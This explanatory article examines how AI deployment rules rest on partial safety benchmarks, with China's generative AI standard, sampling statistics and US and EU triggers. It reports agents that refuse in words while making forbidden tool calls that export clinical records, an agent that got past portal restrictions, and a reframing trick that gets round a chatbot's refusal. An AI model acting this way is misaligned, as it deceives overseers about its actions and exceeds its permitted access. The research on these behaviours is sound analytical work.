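# Deployment thresholds based on partial AI safety benchmarks

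## Safety benchmarks and permission to deploy

A deployment threshold makes permission to release an AI system depend on its score on a safety benchmark. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, with a scoring rule, that measures one aspect of how dangerous or how well safeguarded a system is. Each benchmark covers only some hazards, which are kinds of harm that a system could cause or enable, such as cyberattacks. A benchmark or set of benchmarks is partial if it leaves out some hazards, and a system can pass it and still be dangerous.

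Suppose a company wants to sell an AI assistant to the staff of drug trials. The regulator requires the model to be tested on a list of harmful requests in a chat window, and it refuses enough of them to pass. The company then connects the model to its clinical database. The model is now an agent, meaning it can act through software tools as well as answer questions, but nobody has tested it as one. Someone with no right to the records asks for everything on the patients in a trial. The model politely refuses in its written reply, but it still retrieves the records and exports them.

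This company is imaginary, but Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) observed the same behaviour in *Mind the GAP*, which put six leading models in this position with mock tools. One model wrote "I understand your request but I must follow data protection protocols" while it called the tools for querying clinical data and exporting documents in ways that the test's rules forbade. When the standing instructions encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 conversations and made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was about 7 percent. The calls exposed no real records, and some may have been exploratory calls made before the model refused.

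In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) came closer to the regulator's position. They gave each of five openly available models 384 harmful requests as plain chat, then matched versions of those requests with tools switched on. They checked the tool calls against a list of 20 forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Harmful requests that led to an unsafe tool call | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat |
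|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |

If the pass mark on the chat test were 70 percent, Llama and Qwen would pass. Qwen would be cleared for deployment even though it made unsafe tool calls on more than half of the harmful requests. Command R and Gemma would fail, though they made the fewest unsafe tool calls of the five models. Command R made so few partly because it rarely used tools at all. It used one on only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but a regulator who had only the chat scores could not have predicted the tool-call results.

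Agents have also taken unauthorised actions outside experiments. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and accessed files there, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent was looking up public medical spending for an internal OpenAI test, and it saw aggregate statistics and file names but no personal data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Neither account links the breach to a chat test that the model had passed, so it is an example of the untested behaviour rather than of a failed deployment rule.

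### From hazard to permission

Every rule of this kind is a chain with six links, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Someone lists the hazards. The list can omit the one that matters, as the drug-trial regulator's omitted actions through tools.
2. Someone chooses a test for each hazard. The test can measure something else: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that models can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut.
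3. A scoring rule turns the results into a number. The number can hide how bad the failures were. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed, 166 rely mainly on a pass-or-fail rate, in which a rude joke and a recipe for nerve gas can count the same.
4. A regulator sets the compliance threshold, the score at which a legal consequence begins or ends. There may be no argument for that score over one five points lower.
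5. The law attaches the consequence. It can attach it to the wrong object, for instance by clearing a model once for every product that anyone later builds on it.
6. Someone checks again after release. The check can come late or never. OpenAI noticed the June breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Coverage is the share of the relevant hazards, and of the ways each can occur, that the tests examine. The ways a hazard can occur are easy to overlook. The drug-trial regulator may well have had "disclosure of private data" on its list, but it tested for disclosure by text and not by database query.

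Residual risk is the danger that remains after a system has passed its safety benchmarks, from both measured and unmeasured hazards. The EU's AI Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable for each hazard and overall. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes this requirement.

A little arithmetic shows why a good score can sit beside a large residual risk even for a hazard that the test does cover. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model the expected yearly harm from one route of misuse as

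E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm when it does. The added harm from AI is the difference between this figure with and without the system, summed over all routes. A test in which a model attacks a simulated network gives some evidence about P. It gives none about N or h. If P is one in a thousand, then ten thousand attempts a year produce ten successes and a million attempts produce a thousand, and the score is identical in both cases. N depends heavily on how the developer releases the system. People can copy a model whose inner parameters are public and strip out its protections, so Anterola and colleagues allow for more exposure there than through a public online service. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* makes the same complaint about thresholds on capability: *Open Problems in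 Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes them as registering that harm is possible while often neglecting context such as the threat landscape.

### Capability, safeguards and propensity

Safety tests measure three different things, and a high score does not mean the same in each.

A capability test measures whether a system can do harm, such as breaking into a simulated company network when told to try. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability, roughly, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A high score on a capability test is a bad sign. A safeguard test measures whether the system, with its protections on, refuses or blocks harmful requests, so a high score is a good sign. A propensity test measures how the system tends to behave, for example whether it oversteps its permissions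 while doing a legitimate task. A high propensity score can be good or bad, depending on whether the designers count lapses or runs without them.

Confusing capability results with refusal results leads to odd conclusions. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-2, an early and weak language model, with GPT-5. GPT-5 is better at nearly everything, but a safety assessor may judge it worse for that reason, since GPT-2 is not capable of helping to design a weapon. A rule that averaged capability and refusal results into one "safety score" would combine a measure on which a higher score can indicate more danger with one on which a higher score indicates more safety. Developers also have opposite incentives for the two kinds of test. Where the law attaches burdens to capability, they gain from testing with too little effort to reveal it, and where the law rewards refusals, they gain from training the model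 on requests that resemble the test.

Tests that count bad acts are harder to interpret when a model often does nothing. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80 percent of conversations, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other five models. However, Claude used no tool at all in 74 percent of its conversations. Among conversations with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24 percent. Doing nothing is a fine response to a harmful request, but a regulator cannot tell from the 80 percent figure whether the model distinguishes forbidden calls from permitted ones, which is what matters once a customer needs it to use the tools.

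Many propensity tests are questionnaires in which the tester describes a situation in a few lines and the model picks an answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object that an agent in the same situation would have to work out the relevant facts from a stream of emails, files and chat messages, and could do far more than choose option A or B. Using the answers as a guide to the agent's behavior assumes that the model would act as it answered. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young regard that as an open empirical question on which the early evidence is discouraging.

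Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, go further and call it a category error to judge agents by refusals. Refusal works against harmful content because the harm is in the text. Whether a bank transfer is harmful depends on whose money it is and who authorised it, which can't be determined from the text. They would therefore restrict an agent's permissions from outside the model instead of training it to refuse. The experiments support their criticism of judging agents by refusals more firmly than their claim that safety of action cannot come from the model at all. When Gupta and colleagues added explicit safety instructions, the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls fell from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen.

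### Gates and triggers

A gate is a threshold that a system must meet before anyone may deploy it. China's rule for generative AI sets pass marks of this kind. A trigger is a threshold that subjects a system to further requirements but does not itself allow or forbid deployment. The EU's AI Act contains a trigger. As Koessler and colleagues describe it, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is classed as posing systemic risk, and its provider must then run evaluations, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

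Capability tests work well as triggers and safeguard tests work well as gates, so a careful rule can use them in sequence. According to Bengio and colleagues, many AI companies' safety policies do this. The developer first measures what the model can do. If the model could, for example, meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer adds protections and then examines the remaining risk.

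Mistakes have different consequences in the two designs. A trigger that catches a harmless model wastes some money on evaluations, so a crude measure is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues accept computing power as a first filter but reject it as a basis for the decision to release. The more serious mistake with a trigger is to miss a dangerous system, which then gets no further evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data might do poorly on general benchmarks yet be dangerous in one area.

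### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A rule against deploying any system that scores below 90 percent on a safety benchmark makes that score a necessary condition of permission to deploy. A legislature can create this condition by passing a law. The claim that a system scoring above 90 percent is safe is a separate, factual claim that treats the score as sufficient for safety. It is false whenever the system poses a serious hazard that the benchmark does not test for.

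A capability test can show that a model is able to do something, such as break into a network, but it cannot show that the model is unable to. A model that fails might succeed on other tasks, with other tools or with more effort from the testers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

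A deployment threshold can still be worth having. If systems that refuse few harmful requests are usually dangerous, keeping them off the market prevents harm, even though some systems that pass are dangerous too. The justification is weaker where some systems are safer than one would expect from their scores and others are more dangerous, as was the case with Command R and Qwen.

### The case for a number

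In a 2022 post, *Race to the Top*, Duan argued that benchmarks were widespread in machine learning but still rare in safety research, and that creating them should be a high priority. The benefits listed in the post include tracking the field's progress, giving researchers professional incentives to work on safety, and providing a basis for audits and regulation. Less than four years later, Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks are no longer scarce, but 170 of the 210 test only for risks that their designers had defined in advance.

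The regulatory part of the argument has held up fairly well. A developer who knows the pass mark can plan for it and check before applying whether a product is likely to meet it. Enforcement is also cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, which involved more than 17,000 runs on six models, cost about $120 in access fees. Numbers also allow comparison. Anterola and colleagues point out that AI companies now write their own thresholds and often test against them in private, so a company can do less than its rivals while claiming to meet similar commitments, which puts pressure on the rivals to follow. A common minimum, measured the same way for every company, would relieve some of that pressure and leave any company free to be stricter.

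A threshold also commits people to a standard before they know the result. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable, and that a limit set in advance makes this harder. Such a limit similarly makes it harder for an official to give in to a powerful applicant or a frightened public.

Other industries have had such limits for decades, but theirs apply to how often accidents happen. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A 90 percent refusal rate, by contrast, describes only how a system responds to a list of prompts, and the resulting risk to the public depends on how often people make such requests in real use. When Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of that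 frequency, they found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

Limiting an official's discretion also has a drawback, which depends on what the official may do with a system that passes. If the official can still refuse it, the score is only a necessary condition, and the developer loses much of the predictability. If the official must approve it, the law treats the score as sufficient, and the company in the drug-trial example has a right to sell its agent. A trigger mostly avoids this dilemma for the systems it catches, because an official can apply it mechanically and then exercise judgement.

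Another difficulty is that once money depends on a benchmark score, developers may game it, raising the score without making the system correspondingly safer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target.

Financial regulators met both problems earlier, with credit ratings. A rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, but a loan can go wrong in other ways too. Banking rules turned the grade into a risk weight, the percentage by which a bank multiplies the loan's value to work out how much capital to hold against it. The regulators have since added safeguards against relying too heavily on the grade.

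## How test scores become a pass or a fail in China's rule for generative AI

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Apple had to file its AI features too, and completed the filing on 8 July 2026, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*.

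The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a binding regulation, imposes the duty to file and bans certain content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A separate national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets the pass marks. This standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and its numbers are explicit enough to work out how much a pass proves.

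### The three tests

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The company offering the service (the "provider" in the standard) writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least monthly. The bank must cover all 31 types, though not equally.

| Group | Types | Examples | Minimum questions for each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, promotion of terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
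| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in specialised services such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers | 20 |

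These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so in a bank of 2,000 the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870.

For the content test, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and people mark the model's outputs. An output qualifies if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the outputs must qualify. Keyword filters and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) then mark the outputs from a draw of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of those must also qualify.

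The other two tests concern refusals. The provider writes a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the 17 political and discrimination types. The assessor draws at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those drawn. A second bank of at least 500 questions covers sensitive subjects the model should discuss, including Chinese history, customs, gender and health. The model may refuse at most 5 percent of the 300 or more questions drawn from that bank.

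The test on permitted questions prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. A refusal contains none of the listed risks, so such a model would get full marks on the content test and on the forbidden questions, but it would fail badly on the permitted ones.

The 90 percent pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before the service's own filters remove anything. The test questions are also about risky subjects, which make up only part of what people ask a chatbot. The mark therefore does not mean that a tenth of what the public sees may be harmful. The standard for training data is stricter. People must check at least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images, and find at least 96 percent of them clean.

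A more serious weakness is that the standard does not require providers to keep the questions used for training apart from those used for testing. Section 5.1, on training, suggests that providers build a bank of questions that can draw risky outputs from the model, use the bank to optimise the model, and then test again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, since a model that learns to refuse 2,000 harmful requests will probably refuse some others too. But if a provider uses the same questions for both training and testing, a high score may show only that the model has learned those questions. Monthly updates help only if the provider tests the model on the new questions before training on them.

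### From a score to a filing number

The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is recommended, not legally binding. According to its introduction, however, it supports filing, testing and evaluation. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the 2024 draft, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, expected the standard to become binding in practice because companies must submit documents that follow it.

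The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the procedure. The company assesses its own model and sends the provincial internet office a safety report, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also supplies test accounts, some with its moderation filters on and some with them off. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or the model to address the office's comments and resubmits. If the model passes, the national regulator does its own review and technical evaluation, then either issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

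Officials run their own tests but have not published their contents. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing. The lawyers expected content control to be central, but their accounts conflicted on whether provincial offices tested models or merely forwarded the paperwork. Practice may have differed between provinces. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the Financial Times, describes questions about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the tests had taken months.

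A company that meets the published marks can still be rejected. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, told its customers that provincial offices often want higher scores. Bit Wise reports that NetEase recommended a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported banks of 20,000 to 70,000 questions, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*.

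This discretion weakens one of the main arguments for a numerical threshold, which is that developers know in advance what they have to achieve. But the officials' questions are harder to train for than the company's own. Companies can still prepare for them, and specialised agencies already help companies to pass, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Ben's Bites.

Scholars disagree about whether to call the system registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argued that regulators treated filing as a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise found clear evidence that officials could test a model before launch and block it. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. The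 regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate.

The number of successfully filed services rose from 190 in August 2024, as Bit Wise reports, to 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it had reached 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) cautions against reading this total as a count of models or companies. Some services operate outside the filing system. In April 2026 the regulator began a four-month campaign that targeted unfiled models first, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*.

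Another 955 applications had by then gone through a lighter procedure called registration, which is for products that use a model someone else has filed. The Guangzhou guide does not require a safety assessment report for these. A developer could therefore build a model tested as a chatbot into a product that does something else, without having to submit a report on the new use.

The police take a stricter view of what such developers must do. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security reported on a year of inspections of filed and registered services, as covered in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. Many companies assumed that the underlying model's filing covered them too. The bureau said that anyone offering a service to the public must register and assess it independently, and that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety. It found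 problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60 percent of the companies inspected. Those companies may not be typical, but a filing number evidently did not guarantee that a provider followed the rules.

### Hazards outside the 31 types

The list of 31 types doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, in which a system acts in ways nobody can direct or stop. The nearest entries are the promotion of terrorism, content that endangers national security, and a catch-all for "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". A provider could include questions about nerve agents under the catch-all, but its question bank would also meet the standard if all 50 questions there were about illegal gambling.

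Even the catch-all does not cover loss of control, because all three tests examine the content a system produces rather than what it does. The agent in the drug-trial example would have passed if judged on its written reply. The standard's cybersecurity provisions protect the service from attackers. For example, providers must monitor inputs for malicious instructions and check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. No test measures whether the model could help someone attack another system.

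Even for the listed risks, the tests cover a narrow kind of failure. They do not require red teaming, which means deliberately trying to trick a model into misbehaving. Bit Wise gives the fictional example of a chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, then describes them when the user asks which "false narratives" foreign media spread. Such a chatbot could still pass the refusal test. Real Chinese services were harder to fool than that, partly because they also monitor conversations. A separate Chinese standard deals with adversarial attacks.

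An earlier version did mention the missing hazards. TC260, the technical committee that also proposed the national standard, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in February 2024. The document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped this passage, and the final text does not restore it.

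The deletion removed no test questions or pass marks, because the 2024 document had attached none to those hazards. A provider could mention them in its report without measuring anything. Both versions have the same list of 31 types, the same question bank size and the same 90, 95 and 5 percent marks.

The 2024 document let a provider conclude that it had "partially" met the requirements, whereas under the 2025 standard each item is either compliant or non-compliant. However, the list of risks, which was part of the requirements in 2024, is now in an appendix provided for reference. The 2024 document also explicitly allowed providers to assess themselves or hire an agency, and industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody hired one. CSET (2025), the Georgetown University research centre that translated the documents, considers it unclear how closely companies will follow these standards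 as they rush to release new models.

The rule may well work on the hazards it covers. Researchers outside China have found that Chinese chatbots are often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and a lower likelihood of steering people towards self-harm, according to Wall Street Journal text reposted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*. The comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to the tests rather than to filtered training data or moderation after launch. When the police bureau inspected operators, it found that most were concentrating on making their models produce fewer wrong statements but lacked verifiable control over where outputs and data went, according to Lianhe Zaobao. The bureau did not blame the filing tests, but one would expect this pattern from companies that must pass a test of their models' outputs.

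### Averages and minimums

Within the content test, every question counts the same. If the bank has nᵢ questions on risk type i and the model answers a share sᵢ of them acceptably, its score over the whole bank is

score = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + n₃₁s₃₁) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₃₁)

A type with few questions therefore has little influence on the score, however serious it is. Fourteen of the 31 types need only 20 questions each, which is 1 percent of a bank of 2,000. A model could fail all 200 questions in ten of these types and still score 90 percent if it made no other mistakes.

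The ten failed types could be all seven in the group on other people's rights, plus three of the commercial ones. Such a model would give an unacceptable answer to every question about defamation, privacy or endangering someone's health. It would pass if the assessor used the whole bank, and would pass about 53 percent of the time if the assessor drew 1,000 of the 2,000 questions at random. With nine failed types, that chance rises to about 95 percent.

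Adding questions to the bank does not necessarily help. The minimum stays at 20 per type, so a provider could put all the additional questions into types on which its model does well. A model could fail every question in the fourteen smaller types and still score 97.2 percent with a bank of 10,000 questions, or 98.6 percent with 20,000, the low end of the range that the Wall Street Journal reported. Officials who ask for bigger banks would also have to ask for more questions on each type.

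The refusal test has the same problem despite its higher pass mark. A bank of 500 questions must include at least 20 of each of the 17 types, so a single type can make up as little as 4 percent of the bank. If it included only 20 questions promoting terrorism, a model that answered all of them and refused all the others would have a refusal rate of 96 percent.

The alternative is a minimum for each hazard, under which a model passes only if its worst sᵢ is high enough. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard already sets separate minimums for its requirements, but not for each of the 31 risks. A provider can't make up for a poor refusal rate with good image labelling, because one unmet requirement in that part of the assessment makes the whole part non-compliant.

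Setting a separate pass mark for each hazard could fail many models by chance, because 20 answers give only a very rough estimate for one hazard, while 1,000 pooled answers give a fairly precise average. Suppose the rule required 90 percent on each of the fourteen smaller types, with 20 questions apiece, so that a model could miss at most two in each. A model whose true rate was 90 percent on every type would pass any given type about 68 percent of the time, but all fourteen only about 0.4 percent of the time. Even a model with a true rate of 95 percent on every type would pass all fourteen only about a third of the time.

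More questions and a lower floor fix most of this. Suppose a rule required 100 questions on each of the 31 types, an overall mark of 90 percent and a floor of 80 percent on each type. A model at 90 percent on every type would clear all 31 floors more than 97 percent of the time, while a model at 70 percent on one type would clear that type's floor less than 2 percent of the time. The 3,100 questions would be cheap to run, though having people mark all the answers would cost more.

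An average is more acceptable the closer the hazards are in severity. If a slur about someone's region and a slur about someone's occupation do about equal harm, it matters little which a model produces more often, and the pooled score is more reliable than the separate scores. An average makes no sense across hazards of very different severity, because avoiding slurs about occupations doesn't make up for giving instructions for a nerve agent. A severe hazard would also need a minimum score far higher than 80 percent.

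### Sampling error and repeated attempts

Luck affects even a simple pass mark on a single hazard. Let q be the model's true rate, the share of acceptable answers it would give over an endless supply of similar questions. A test of 1,000 questions only estimates q. If the questions are independent, the number of unacceptable answers follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of getting 100 or fewer is

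P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) × (1 − q)ᵏ × q¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to k = 100

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 1,000. The standard deviation of the score, which measures its typical error, is √(q(1 − q)/1000). At a true rate of 90 percent this comes to about 0.95 percentage points. If P is the chance of passing once, the chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)⁵.

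| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing in one attempt | Chance of passing at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 88% | 2.7% | 13% |
| 89% | 17% | 60% |
| 90% | 53% | 98% |
| 91% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A single attempt distinguishes quite well between a model with a true pass rate of 88 percent and one with a rate of 92 percent. Allowing five attempts lowers the effective pass mark from 90 percent to about 89 percent. The refusal tests are less precise because they use fewer questions. With 300 questions, a model whose true refusal rate is 93 percent reaches the 95 percent mark about one time in ten.

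These figures are for one count, but the standard requires two on the content test, one by people and one by software. Having to pass both lowers the chance of passing by an amount that depends on how many questions the two samples share and how often the two marking methods agree.

The figures also depend on treating the questions as a sample of everything of that kind that users might ask. If the aim is only to measure how the model does on the bank itself, drawing half of a 2,000-question bank gives a more precise estimate. A model that fails 12 percent of the bank would then pass about 0.4 percent of the time rather than 2.7 percent. But the extra precision applies only to the bank, and a provider can write a bank that poorly represents what its users ask.

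Repetitive questions make the result depend more on luck. Suppose the 1,000 questions are really 100 questions in ten wordings each, and the model always responds the same way to all ten. The test then has only 100 independent results, and a model with a true rate of 88 percent passes about a third of the time. A provider rushing to fill a bank of thousands of questions might well include this kind of repetition.

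Providers can easily make repeated attempts under the Chinese system. They run the content test themselves, and the standard doesn't limit how many times they can draw a sample or require them to report the samples that failed. At the official stage, companies routinely resubmit after a failure.

If a company fails, improves its model and then passes, the test has served its purpose. The calculation for five attempts applies to a company that changes nothing and relies on chance. The problem is worse if a company corrects only the answers it got wrong and then retakes the same questions, because its score will almost certainly rise while its true rate may hardly change. A regulator could guard against both by using new questions each time and counting every attempt.

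### Safety margins

A safety margin is the difference between the true rate a regulator wants and the test score it requires. To be confident that a model's true rate is at least 90 percent, the regulator has to require a score above 90 percent, because about half of the models with a true rate of exactly 90 percent will score at least that high, and so will some worse models.

To set the margin, the regulator first decides how often it will tolerate passing a model that is right at the limit. If it chooses 5 percent and asks 1,000 independent questions, the model may give at most 84 unacceptable answers, a pass mark of 91.6 percent. If companies may try five times, the pass mark must rise to about 92.2 percent to keep the overall chance of passing such a model at 5 percent.

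Raising the pass mark makes more good models fail. A model with a true rate of 92 percent passes the original mark 99 percent of the time, but it passes a mark of 91.6 percent only about 70 percent of the time. A larger test reduces these failures. With 10,000 questions, the pass mark need only be about 90.5 percent, and the same model would almost always pass.

The standard requires a model to refuse 95 percent of forbidden questions, but NetEase advises aiming for 97, which in effect adds an informal margin. On a 300-question test, a model whose true refusal rate is exactly 95 percent has a 57 percent chance of scoring at least 95 percent and about a 6.5 percent chance of scoring at least 97. The provincial offices may have wanted higher scores for other reasons, such as political caution. Officials apply the margin unofficially and it varies by province, so a company can't plan for it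 as it could for a published one.

A margin of this kind accounts only for chance in which questions are drawn. It does not help with hazards missing from the question bank, and it helps very little with a model trained on the questions. If memorising answers adds five points to a model's score, a margin of 1.6 points will not offset the gain.

### The limit on proving that failures are rare

For the worst hazards, a regulator would want no failures at all, but a model can have no failures on a test and still have a failure rate above zero. A model that gives an unacceptable answer to one in 10,000 questions about biological weapons would have about a 90 percent chance of answering 1,000 independent questions without a failure.

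The most that the result supports is an upper limit. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If every answer is acceptable, the limit p is about 0.3 percent for 1,000 trials, about 6 percent for the 50 questions that the Chinese standard requires on a political risk, and about 14 percent for the 20 it requires on endangering someone's health. The standard, however, permits 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000.

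A failure rate of 0.3 percent is tolerable for rude jokes but far too high for catastrophic harms, because so many people use these systems. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June 2026, according to a Chinese internet agency's report cited by ABC Color. If one in 10,000 of them made a single dangerous request in a year, a failure rate of 0.3 percent would let 210 of those 70,000 requests succeed. Many of those 210 people would lack the skill or the will to go further, but if the requests were for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, one person with both could cause a catastrophe.

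Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Matching the aviation guideline of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion failure-free hours. Software can ask millions of questions, but someone has to write that many distinct ones, and the marking has to be reliable. If the automatic marker misses half of the bad answers, the upper limit doubles. If it always misses one kind of bad answer, a test with no recorded failures gives no information about how common that kind is.

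The arithmetic also assumes that dangerous requests arrive at random, like the questions in the test. But people who want a weapon rephrase a request until some version works, and they can then share it with others. The failure rate for everyone who copies that wording may be close to 100 percent.

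## Benchmark thresholds in American, European and company rules

China requires a model to reach a set score on a content test before release. American and European law mostly uses triggers instead, and sets no score at which a model counts as fit to deploy. Outside China, gates exist mainly as proposals and as companies' promises about their own models.

The newest American trigger is in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The best-known proposal for an American gate is in Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July.

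| Rule | Gate or trigger | What the threshold measures | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Trigger, with voluntary consequences | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | National Security Agency, in secret |
| Hassabis's proposal, designation | Trigger | AI capabilities, on benchmarks still to be chosen | A new standards body |
| Hassabis's proposal, assessment | Voluntary at first, then a gate | Cyber and biological threats, deception, evasion of safeguards | The same body |
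| California's frontier AI law | Trigger | Training compute above 10^26 operations | State legislature |
| EU AI Act | Trigger | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or capabilities and reach | EU legislators and the European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Gate, for companies that sign | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Each company |
| xAI's framework, August 2025 | Gate | Answers to restricted queries, dishonesty | xAI |

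### The classified cyber benchmark

The executive order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The early access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

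The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. A developer that learns its model is over the threshold can therefore decline to hand it over and release it the next day.

Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that the designation itself is not voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order supports this reading, since it creates no right enforceable in court and directs officials to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

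Secrecy solves one problem with the Chinese test, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But it also prevents anyone outside the government from judging the benchmark's coverage. The benchmark might consist of realistic attacks on defended networks or of textbook puzzles about software bugs, and calling a model "covered" would mean something quite different in each case.

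The order's benchmark also measures only one hazard. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would stay below the threshold, however good the cyber tests were.

On 3 August, two days after the order's 60-day mark, the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies reviewed it at the White House the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on those meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and employees would have limited use of them. Several kinds of official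 would take part, rather than one agency.

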